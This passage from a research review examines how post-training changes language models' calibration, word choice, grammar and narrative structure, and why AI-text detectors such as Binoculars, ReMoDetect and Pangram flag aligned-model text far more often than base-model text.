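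The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. By the paper's formula, the overconfidence measure can never exceed the ECE, yet it does in the reported results, so the researchers probably averaged it over fewer answers than the formula states. The rise to 0.98 must also come from a different measure of confidence than the ECEs. After training, the model solved 42.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, so an average confidence of 0.98 would put the ECE at 0.55 or more, but the paper reports 0.37.

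Ma and colleagues also found a way to keep the accuracy without the overconfidence. Their model writes a confidence score after each answer and receives a separate reward that increases as the score gets closer to a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with how many of the answers sampled for the same problem were right. Training applies the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens and the accuracy reward only to the answer tokens. This method lowered the ECE to 0.128 at about the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR.

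### Confidence stated in words

If tuning distorts token probabilities, asking the model how sure it is might give a better measure of its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), which found that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. In their own tests, the token probabilities were better calibrated. For tuned models with chat templates, the average ECE on MMLU was 0.22 for the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for phrases such as "somewhat high" and 0.61 for percentages.

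Part of the difference comes from the test. For P(True) and stated confidence, the researchers asked about all four options, three of which were always wrong, so a model that gives every option high confidence scores very poorly. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315%. Ma and colleagues also found stated confidence worse calibrated than token probabilities on mathematics, both before and after RLVR, even though they asked only about the model's own answer. The earlier finding therefore does not hold for tuned models in general.

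Stated confidence is also higher when an answer appears to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. In the assistant's turn, average confidence was 16 points higher when measured by P(True), 18 when given as a percentage and 27 when expressed in phrases. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, so the effect did not require the model to have chosen the answer.

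Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models had no way to distinguish their own text from anyone else's. A chat template provides a way by labelling each turn. The bias towards a model's own answers is the opposite of chatbots' better-known tendency to agree with users. A simple remedy might be to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

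*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026) shows a sharper contrast between words and token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o received a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, with an instruction to draw one answer at random. Each condition used 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. The score is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

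For the 70/30 target, the model answered A every time, a distance of 0.30. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Eight versions of the sampling prompt, including one with step-by-step instructions for a sampling algorithm, had average distances between 0.43 and 0.52 over five targets. When the researchers asked for the whole distribution at once, as a list of examples or as probabilities, the average distance was 0.03.

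Since the prompt stated the target, the model could describe it by doing little more than repeating it. The study's test on opinion surveys is harder. GPT-4o answered 100 survey questions in the role of 100 different people, and the pooled answers were a distance of 0.46 from those of real respondents. Asking for the population's answers in a single request reduced the distance to 0.22. The model had retained some information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers did not reflect.

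The study links the failure to post-training. For OLMo-2, the average distance over five targets grew at each stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Extra pretraining did not have the same effect. A Qwen2.5 model further pretrained on code scored 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version.

Raising the temperature does little to correct distortions this large. On some targets, GPT-4o's top token had a logit at least 14 higher than the runner-up, which makes it over a million times as likely. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, the top token would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

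These results agree with *Just Ask for Calibration* that a model's words can contain information that its token probabilities have lost. But describing how a population would answer requires knowledge about other people, whereas stating confidence requires judging one particular answer, which the model may treat as its own. A model that is good at describing a population's answers, the ability verbalized sampling relies on, may therefore still be bad at stating its confidence.

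### What this means for tracing text

Likelihood-based detectors score a text by how probable its tokens are under a language model, so sharpening changes their scores. Suppose human writers choose one word 60% of the time and an alternative 40% of the time, a base model matches these rates exactly, and tuning sharpens the model's probabilities to 73% and 27%. The table gives the average negative log probability per choice, where a lower number means more predictable text.

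| | Human text | Tuned model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by the base model | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Scored by the tuned model | 0.72 | 0.58 |

Text from the base model would have the same average scores as human text. The tuned model's text has a different average under either scorer, and the difference is clearer when the tuned model is the scorer. Over 100 independent choices of this kind, the gap under the tuned model adds up to about 14, while the totals for either kind of text have a standard deviation of about 5. A detector could tell many of the texts apart, even though no single word choice is unusual for a human.

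This is an inference from the shared probabilities, because none of the calibration experiments above measured detection. Calibration could also improve without making a model's prose harder to recognise. Xie and colleagues cut the ECE to about a fifth of its starting value with SFT, but for the open-ended tasks they trained the model on its own correct answers to preserve its style.

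## Changes in vocabulary, grammar and structure

Tuned models use certain words and grammatical constructions far more often than their base models do, so much of the familiar chatbot style probably comes from post-training. How much of it comes from preference fine-tuning is less clear. AI text also differs from human text in plot, argument and choice of detail, but the main studies of those differences include no base models, so they can't show that tuning causes them.

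### Overused words

Readers began to treat words such as "delve" and "intricate" as signs of AI soon after chatbots became popular. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback causes models to overuse such words. They took the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had Llama 3.2-3B Base and its Instruct version continue each one. They compared word frequencies in the two sets of continuations, each of more than two million words.

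| Occurrences per million words | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| *nuanced* | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| *firstly* | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| *underscore* (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| *radar* | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The ratios for rare words are imprecise, since 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences. "Radar" is on the list because a few abstracts were about radar and the Instruct model kept to the topic. The overall pattern is clearer. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used all but one of them more often than the scientists did in the real second halves.

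This comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference learning. Juzek and Ward attribute the change mainly to preference learning because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning makes models overuse words. But supervised fine-tuning data full of polished answers could have the same effect, so they also tested human preferences directly.

Llama Instruct wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts from keywords. For 30 of the abstracts, the researchers paired a version containing many of the words that Llama Instruct favoured with a version of similar length containing few. They recruited 400 people to choose which version they preferred. The participants came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nearly half failed attention checks, rushed or answered too few questions. The rest gave 4,039 ratings and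 chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report that this preference is statistically significant, but their experiment only suggests that it exists. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their regression allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The very small p-value they give for the regression comes from testing whether the preference differs from 0%, not from 50%.

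It also can't explain "delve", because the researchers removed every version containing any of the 21 best-known AI words. "Nuanced" wasn't on that list, and participants chose the word-heavy version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for other pairs. Some participants may already have learned to dislike the word, but Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

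If raters do have a preference this small, training could still magnify it. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log odds that raters prefer the first. For a split of 52.4 to 47.6, the difference is about 0.1. If the KL penalty is weak, training can turn that difference into a near certainty that the model gives the preferred answer (see the section on optimising for preferences).

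### Reward models and "not X, but Y"

RLHF trains a model to raise its reward score, so reward models give more direct evidence of what the method encourages. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", a construction that readers associate with chatbots in both Chinese and English. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers, though the humans were responding to different prompts.

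Very few of the models' uses were wrong, but 53% of the 307 that the researchers classified were unnecessary, compared with a third of 33 human uses. For example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU without success, but the mention of the CPU is unnecessary if nobody has suggested that it is the bottleneck.

Peng and colleagues rewrote the sentences as "Y, not X" and scored both versions with five reward models. Where the construction was unnecessary, three of the models scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, and the fifth tended to score the rewritten version higher. The first three still tended to score the original higher when a separate model had rated the two versions equal in quality.

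In open-weight models with published checkpoints, both SFT and preference tuning tended to make the construction more frequent. Most of those checkpoints still used it less often than the human writers did, so they don't reproduce the overuse found in commercial models.

### Grammar in base and tuned models

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) makes the broadest comparison of grammar. The researchers gave six models roughly the first 500 words of human texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and film scripts, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then compared the results with the next 500 words of the originals, using 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to distinguish kinds of writing. The table shows how often GPT-4o used some of these features relative to the human writers.

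| Feature | Example | Rate relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | She left, *slamming the door* | 5.3 |
| *That* clause as subject | *That he lied* is obvious | 2.6 |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | *development*, *robustness* | 2.1 |
| Two phrases joined by a conjunction | *clear and simple* | 1.9 |
| Passive with no agent | The window *was broken* | about 0.5 |

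OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, but the study included base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The base models used most features at close to human rates. The Instruct models moved towards the dense, noun-heavy style of GPT-4o, even when continuing informal speech. The larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

Vocabulary changed in a similar way. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Llama 3 70B Instruct used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did. The base models' most overused words look more like accidents. "Deborah" tops the list for Llama 3 8B largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

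These results are good evidence that post-training causes much of the difference, since the base and Instruct models share the same pretraining. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, but Llama's Instruct models also went through preference training, and the study can't separate their effects.

Base-model text could also be distinguished from human writing. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, could typically tell one model's text from human text with 93% to 98% accuracy. A simpler classifier, which only adds up the effects of individual features, did about as well on the tuned models but was only about 75% accurate on the Llama base models. Base-model text therefore seems to differ from human writing mainly in how features combine, while tuning also makes individual features distinctive.

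The shift also appears in longer phrases. Anand and colleagues measured how much of each text matched pre-2023 web text word for word. In all five domains, human writing had the longest matches, followed by base-model text and then aligned text. Most detectors also flagged the aligned text more often than the base-model text.

### Signals below the wording

A writer can replace "tapestry" or rephrase a sentence without changing the plot of a story or the argument of an article. Three studies tested whether choices about plot and argument also distinguish AI text. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) examined fiction, *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) examined company blog posts, and *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026) examined long web documents of several kinds.

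StoryScope and SlopShape use a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each text, such as whether the narrator explains the theme or whether a blog post states its thesis before the first section. Both discard the questions about style and train a classifier on the remaining answers.

IdeaLens replaces each document with an outline. A language model lists the document's points in order, giving each a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description. Before training, another model paraphrases the outlines to remove phrases copied from the documents. A classifier then learns to predict from these outlines whether Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled the original text as human or AI.

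| Study | Material | Input to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 10,272 short stories, each with five AI versions | Answers to 257 narrative questions | Macro-F1 of 93.2 |
| Madler | 2,250 blog posts from before ChatGPT, each with five AI versions | Answers to 176 structural questions | Macro-F1 of 97.0 |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | 19 test sets, after training on web documents | Outlines | 91.1% of AI texts caught, with 0.6% false positives |

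Macro-F1 measures accuracy on a scale up to 100 and gives human and AI texts equal weight, even though there are five times as many AI texts. Classifiers trained on the full wording did even better, scoring close to 100 for both stories and blog posts. The same answers also carry some information about which model wrote a text.

### How much wording remains

In StoryScope and SlopShape, the model answering the questions reads the full text, so wording could influence its answers. Both studies checked this by having AI models edit their own output. In StoryScope, Gemini removed clichés and overwrought prose from 278 of its stories, and the score fell from 95.5 to 93.9. In SlopShape, all five models reworded their posts, and the score fell from 97.0 to 96.1. Adding the style questions raised these scores to 98.0 and 97.3.

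Madler's rewording was a fairly weak test, however. It broke up 73% of the 13-word sequences in the posts, but the score of a classifier using only the style questions also fell just one point, from 88.1 to 87.1. The test therefore doesn't show that structure survives an edit that removes style. The classifiers' mistakes are better evidence that structure adds information beyond style. Of 1,740 posts, the structural classifier misclassified 29 and the style classifier 101, with only 9 posts misclassified by both.

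IdeaLens has a stronger control. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a second classifier on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels and underlying model. When AI models wrote documents from detailed human outlines, the outline classifier flagged 7% of them as AI-written and the full-text classifier flagged 87%. When people wrote 50 stories from AI outlines, the figures were 68% and 0%. The outlines must therefore contain a signal largely independent of who chose the words, although 50 stories by 17 computer scientists are a small sample.

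### Tidy plots and generic details

AI fiction tends to be explicit and orderly. StoryScope found that the narrator explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. AI stories also more often lacked subplots (79% vs. 57%) and conveyed emotion through bodily sensations (81% vs. 38%). The narrator addressed the reader directly in 28% of human stories and 7% of AI ones.

AI blog posts are similarly tidy. A typical one announces its thesis and structure, contrasts its subject with an outdated way of working, and restates the thesis at the end. A classifier using only nine features of this kind reached a macro-F1 of 90.1. Madler also measured how unusual each post's structure was. The human post was the most unusual of the six versions in 86% of cases, compared with 17% expected by chance.

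IdeaLens finds differences in the content itself. AI texts favour details that would fit any similar subject, make claims that go beyond the evidence and leave out drawbacks. One human reviewer of a camera complains that a tripod blocks the battery compartment. An AI review of a speaker praises its "premium audio fidelity", which could describe almost any expensive speaker. The order of the points mattered little, since shuffling the outlines left the classifier's AUROC at 0.993.

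### Why these studies can't identify the cause

StoryScope, SlopShape and IdeaLens compare human writing with text from aligned models and find a stable AI style. They include no base models, so they do not show that preference tuning produced that style.

The prompts are a serious alternative explanation. In StoryScope and SlopShape, the models wrote from short briefs that another model had reconstructed from the human texts. The human writers knew their own business or had a whole story in mind, while the models had to invent whatever the brief left out. In IdeaLens, when AI models wrote from human plans, the outline classifier flagged 95% of documents if the prompt gave only the topic, but 7% if it gave a full outline. Some of the generic detail in AI text may therefore come from a lack of information in the prompt.

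Another weakness of SlopShape is that all its human posts predate ChatGPT, while its AI posts date from August 2026. However, Madler found that the structural features could not predict when a human post was published. Madler also runs a company that helps businesses become more visible in AI search, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Tuning may contribute to the sameness of AI stories, since Springer and colleagues found less variety in tuned models' stories than in those of their base models. A direct test would apply StoryScope's questions to stories written from the same premises by a base model and by its SFT and DPO checkpoints.

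### How long the markers last

The frequency of individual words can rise and fall within a few years. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracks 80 such terms in academic articles. Most rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, but 30 became less common in 2025. The table shows the share of articles containing each of three of these terms.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
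|---|---|---|---|---|
| *delve* | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| *nuanced* | 0.8% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| *leverages* | 0.6% | 2.0% | 5.4% | 8.7% |

Changes in the models explain part of the decline. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models used "delve" and "intricate" much less often than the older ones. When asked for titles, newer models such as GPT-5 nano tended to use "via" and "beyond", and both words became unusually common in real paper titles from 2025.

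Writers have also begun to avoid words that became known as signs of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes earlier research in which several of these words dropped sharply in early 2024, while less conspicuous words such as "significant" kept rising. The decline of "delve" therefore does not mean that researchers are using AI less. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates from vocabulary that language models influenced 15.3% of abstracts in civil and environmental engineering in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025.

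It is harder to determine whether people are adopting the words themselves, because readers of a published paper can't tell whether its author or a chatbot chose "nuanced". Speech is better evidence, and *Who Accommodates Whom?* cites causal evidence that using language models changes how people speak. Juzek and Ward note that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, so some might have spread anyway.

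Grammar and structure may remain useful markers for longer than vocabulary. Across four collections of abstracts, *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) finds that words have become longer and sentence structure flatter since 2022, even as some marker words have become less common. Russell and colleagues expect narrative habits to persist because changing them means rewriting the story. But StoryScope and SlopShape used the same five models, so neither shows whether these habits persist across model generations.

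### Why a list of telltale words is a weak detector

Even a greatly overused word is absent from most AI texts. Llama 3.2-3B Instruct used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as its base model did, but that was only 51 times per million words, so about 2.5% of its 500-word texts would contain it. "Tapestry" was a much stronger marker of GPT-4o, but it was missing from 77% of that model's texts.

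People also use these words. "Paradigm" appeared in 4.8% of academic articles in 2022 and 10.1% in 2025. If human use stayed the same, almost half the 2025 articles containing the word would have contained it without AI. A longer list of words would catch more AI texts but also flag more human ones, and it would need constant updating as models and people's writing changed.

Marker words are more useful for measuring AI use across many documents than for judging a single one, because a small shift in frequency becomes clear in a large enough sample. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI*, a study of almost half a million web pages, found that certain words, phrases and punctuation were much more common in the AI-generated text as a whole, but even the trained detector Pew used sometimes misjudged individual pages.

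## Why detectors catch aligned text more often than base-model text

In an experiment by Anand and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of texts from aligned models as AI-written, but only 9.2% of the texts that base models wrote from the same openings. This is partly because post-training moves text away from human writing, and probably also because detectors recognise the style of chatbots better than they recognise machine-generated text in general. Detectors trained on base-model text can catch most of it, so a low flag rate does not mean that it is indistinguishable from human writing.

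### Likelihood scores

The simplest detectors run a text through a language model and compute the average negative log probability of its tokens, called the log-perplexity. Machine text usually scores lower than human text because models mostly choose probable tokens. But a prompt can make a strange text predictable, and the detector doesn't have the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 passage about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The subject is unsurprising given the prompt, but without the prompt the passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human text.

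Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by comparing the text with what a model might have written at each point. It uses the base model Falcon-7B and its tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct:

1. The tuned model gives a probability, q, to each token in the text. The average negative log of these probabilities is the log-perplexity.
2. At each position, the base model gives a probability, p, to every possible next token. The software computes −Σ p log q over the vocabulary and averages the result over all positions. This is the cross-perplexity.
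3. The software divides the log-perplexity by the cross-perplexity and labels the text as machine-written if the ratio is below 0.901.

The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars identified it correctly.

The formula also implies that the detector will tend to miss long texts sampled from Falcon-7B's unaltered distribution. The expected log-perplexity of such a text equals the cross-perplexity, so the text scores about 1, which is also the average for human texts. The table applies the formula to the example from the section on calibration, in which people and the base model split a word choice 60/40 and the tuned model splits it 73/27.

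| Writer | Log-perplexity | Cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Tuned model | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Only the tuned model's text falls below the threshold. Real base models don't match human writing this closely, and Hans and colleagues detected text from Falcon-7B and Llama 2 models. A lower temperature or a top-p limit makes a base model's text more predictable, which lowers its score. But the method flags only text that is unusually predictable. Random strings of tokens scored about 1.35 on average, well within the range it classifies as human.

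Some human texts are too predictable for the method. Of 11 famous texts, three scored below the threshold. The US Constitution scored lowest, at 0.76, because language models have largely memorised it.

Fast-DetectGPT, another likelihood detector, compares the text's log probability with that of alternative tokens sampled at the same positions. It expresses the difference in standard deviations, and a large positive value suggests that a machine wrote the text.

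### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. It can use any regularity that separates the two groups, including the structural patterns described in the previous section, but only if that regularity appears in its training examples.

Lee, Tack and Shin (2024), in *ReMoDetect*, tested a classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions. Its AUROC was 0.998 on similar answers from ChatGPT and 0.967 on answers from Claude 3. On stories by Claude 3 it was 0.24, so the classifier usually rated the human story as more likely to be machine-written. The change of genre evidently hurt performance more than the change of model.

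An older OpenAI detector trained on text from GPT-2, a base model, had an average AUROC of about 0.69 on text from aligned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. GPT-2 is also much older and weaker than those models, so alignment is not the only difference, but the result shows that a detector trained on one kind of machine text may not work well on another.

Some detectors train a classifier on features derived from token likelihoods. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) presents DivEye, which uses GPT-2 to compute each token's surprisal, or negative log probability. DivEye summarises these values with nine statistics, including their average, their variance and how abruptly they change from token to token. A classifier then learns which combinations of statistics are typical of machine-written text. Unlike a detector with a single threshold, it can learn to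 flag text whose surprisal is too high or too erratic. DivEye labelled 99.99% of random token sequences as machine-written, whereas Binoculars classified such sequences as human-written.

### Reward models as detectors

Since RLHF trains models to score highly with a reward model, Lee and colleagues reasoned that a reward model should score aligned models' text above human text. They tested this with a small existing reward model that had not been trained for detection. Its AUROC was 0.928 for stories by GPT-4. Across stories, news and biomedical text, its AUROC averaged only 0.79, and it caught 16.7% of GPT-4's texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

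They then trained the reward model to score ChatGPT's answers above human answers to the same questions. To limit overfitting, they penalised changes in the model's scores on its original preference data. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half of each human text, and trained the reward model to rank these mixed texts between the human and machine ones. The resulting detector, ReMoDetect, had an average AUROC of 0.979 on GPT-4 texts and caught 77% of them at the same false-positive rate.

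The first result is better evidence about preference tuning than the second. The reward model in the first was trained only to predict what raters prefer, so its success suggests that GPT-4's text has more of those qualities than human text does. ReMoDetect was trained on ChatGPT's text, so it could succeed by recognising chatbot style, whether or not preference tuning produced that style.

ReMoDetect also worked on text from a model without preference tuning. The table compares OLMo-7B-SFT, trained with SFT only, with three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3, trained with SFT and DPO. It shows AUROCs averaged over the same three kinds of text.

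| Detector | OLMo-7B-SFT | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A model can evidently be easy to detect without preference tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest that SFT examples already reflect human preferences. Phi-3's lower likelihood score does not show that DPO made its text harder to detect, because the two families also differ in their pretraining. The main experiments include no base models, so they can't show how much of the gap in reward arose during post-training.

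A later detector, *HLPD* (Dai, Jiang and Deng, 2025), reverses the approach by training the scoring model to give human writing a higher probability than AI revisions of it. On human texts that GPT models had rewritten, it improved on ReMoDetect by about 9% on average.

### Three continuations of the same opening

The experiment by Anand and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of post-training on detection. The researchers took openings of 75 to 100 tokens from 500 human texts, 100 from each of five domains, and had the models continue them at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed the shared openings before testing the continuations.

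The word-for-word matches in the previous section came from an index of about 3.5 terabytes of text. For every word in a continuation, the researchers found the longest passage starting at that word that also appeared in the index. The table gives the average length of these matches in words.

| Domain | Human | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Fiction | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
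| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

The human figures are inflated because the index includes some of the collections the human texts came from. The comparison between base and aligned models is fairer, though base models may have recited some passages from memory. Base and aligned models differed more in long matches. In fiction, matches of at least ten words covered 26% of base-model text and 12% of aligned text.

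The researchers then ran seven detectors on the continuations. These are the flag rates for the two that were best at telling aligned text from human text:

| Detector | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 9.2% | 98.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.9% | 84.5% |

Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that did not flag aligned text more often than base-model text. It also wrongly flagged more human text, so its result is weak evidence against the pattern.

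Both the base and the aligned texts came from machines, so the detectors were responding to something other than machine origin. In a collection with equal numbers of base and aligned texts like these, Pangram would miss 46% of the texts and GPTZero 56%. The ranking of detectors would not reflect these misses, because the researchers based it only on human and aligned text.

Anand and colleagues also found that a targeted change to the aligned models' internal activations made text from most of these models harder to detect. This suggests that the detectors were responding partly to a trait the models acquired in post-training.

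### What else could widen the gap

Length is unlikely to explain the result, because the continuations were similar in length. Differences in quality are harder to rule out. The researchers discarded degenerate base-model outputs, such as repetitive ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 help select the better ones. This filtering could have widened the gap, although they describe it as making the test conservative. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a likelihood detector would probably flag it, and removing it would lower the base model's flag rate. With a detector that classifies incoherent text as human, filtering would raise that rate. The 9.2% therefore applies to selected base-model text and may not hold for unfiltered output.

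The base and aligned models also received different prompts. Base models received the opening as plain text, sometimes with a line such as "The following is a short story." Aligned models received a chat request that described the topic and gave the first 50 tokens of the opening. As a check, the researchers gave three aligned models the same plain prompts as their base versions. The aligned models still had higher flag rates, by 51 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 31 for Qwen2.5-7B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B.

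Pangram's average gap in the main experiment was 89 points. If the check also used Pangram, the prompt format may explain much of the gap for Llama and Qwen but little of it for Gemma. This fits Yun and colleagues' finding that chat templates make tuned models' answers less varied. Plain prompts also made the aligned models write much worse, so the drop in quality could have affected the check's results.

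The part of the gap that remains could come from SFT examples, preference data, safety training or formatting conventions.

### One Llama model before and after RLHF

Testing a model after each training stage can narrow down the cause. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, compared three versions of Meta's original Llama-7B: the base model, an SFT version and a version trained with RLHF after SFT. They did this for two tasks, following general instructions and answering technical questions from Stack Exchange. The table shows the AUROC for telling 100 model texts from 100 human ones.

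| Task and detector | Base | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Technical questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Technical questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF tends to make text easier to detect, but their results support this only for instructions. On technical questions, Fast-DetectGPT did worse after each stage, and GPTZero's improvement after SFT disappeared after RLHF. With 100 texts in each group, the standard errors are roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is well beyond chance, but the fall from 0.91 to 0.84 is borderline.

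The training data may explain why the tasks differ. For instructions, the SFT examples came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and language models replaced human raters. For technical questions, people had written the answers and voted on them. RLHF may therefore make text easier to detect mainly when the model learns from other models' writing and judgements. Xu and Zubiaga suggest something similar about exposure to machine-written text. But the technical answers also contained code, which GPTZero may handle poorly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data.

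Length is a serious confound in the instruction task. Average answer length tripled after SFT and rose again after RLHF, and both detectors generally did better on longer answers. For example, when asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model generated "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus," while the RLHF model produced 85 words on drainage, acidity, compost, watering and sunlight.

The share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after SFT and 0.18 after RLHF. This measure doesn't correct for length, so the drop may partly reflect differences in answer length rather than more repetition. The similarity in meaning between answers hardly changed.

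The human texts were also a poor match. For the instruction task, they were expert answers to biomedical questions, while the models answered questions on everyday subjects. A detector could have separated the two groups partly by topic. That problem affects all three versions of the model, so it can't easily explain the rise from one stage to the next, but it makes the absolute values unreliable.

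### Detectors trained on base-model text

If detectors miss base-model text because they haven't learned to recognise it, training on such text should help. Basani and Chen tested this with eight variants of Olmo 3 7B, including the base model, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models. They trained one detector on text from all eight, balanced with human text, and tested it on held-out text.

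Detection accuracy was 97.33% for the base model, the lowest of the eight, and 100% for the variants with DPO and for those trained to reason. If each variant's test set contained 150 texts, a quarter of the 600 that the researchers mention, 97.33% means only four errors. The texts also came from a range of temperatures and top-p settings, some of which may have made the base model unusually repetitive. The experiment shows that a detector can learn to catch this base model, but it is too small to measure how much harder its text is to detect.

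A test on text from GPT-J, an early open base model, points the same way. The human and machine texts came from many domains.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.59 |
| Binoculars | 0.69 |
| DivEye | 0.97 |

The two likelihood detectors were not trained on GPT-J's text and did only moderately better than guessing. DivEye, which was trained on such text, correctly classified 89% of the machine texts and 91% of the human ones. All three rely on token probabilities from language models, so those probabilities contained much more information about base-model text than a single likelihood score captures.

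Training doesn't fully remove the difficulty. When the benchmark combined text from many models and domains, DivEye correctly identified 83% of machine texts but wrongly flagged 26% of human ones.

In theory, base-model text should also be harder to detect because pretraining pushes a model towards the distribution of human writing, while preference tuning optimises for something else. If a model matched that distribution exactly, no detector could do better than chance. This fits the results of Reinhart and colleagues, whose simpler classifier had more trouble with base-model text than with tuned models' text. Their more flexible classifier detected both well, so the match is far from exact.

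Both explanations for the low flag rates therefore have support: base-model text is closer to human writing, and existing detectors are poorly suited to finding the differences that remain. Commercial detectors' training data are mostly private, but their customers mainly want to catch chatbot text, so most of the machine-written examples are probably chatbot text. Researchers could estimate how much each explanation matters by training one classifier on human and base-model continuations of the same openings and another on human and aligned ones. If the first classifier caught nearly as large a share of base-model text as the second caught of aligned text, the low rates for Pangram and GPTZero would mostly reflect how developers built those detectors.

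For now, a "human" verdict from such a detector is better understood to mean that the text lacks chatbot style. This matters little to a teacher whose students use ChatGPT, but more to a website that wants to block automated spam, because anyone can download an open base model to generate spam.

### Error rates of commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors are very accurate on ordinary chatbot text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Their 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The machine-written passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

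Pangram's false-positive and false-negative rates were essentially zero on medium and long passages and slightly higher on short ones. Of the other two commercial detectors, GPTZero had the lower false-positive rate and OriginalityAI had the higher AUROC. Both became unreliable on passages under 50 words and on text altered by a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas consider the RoBERTa detector unsuitable for high-stakes use.

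One proposed way to compare detectors that score text on different scales starts with the highest false-positive rate an institution can tolerate. The institution adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within that limit, then compares how much AI text each one still catches. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram stayed within it without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

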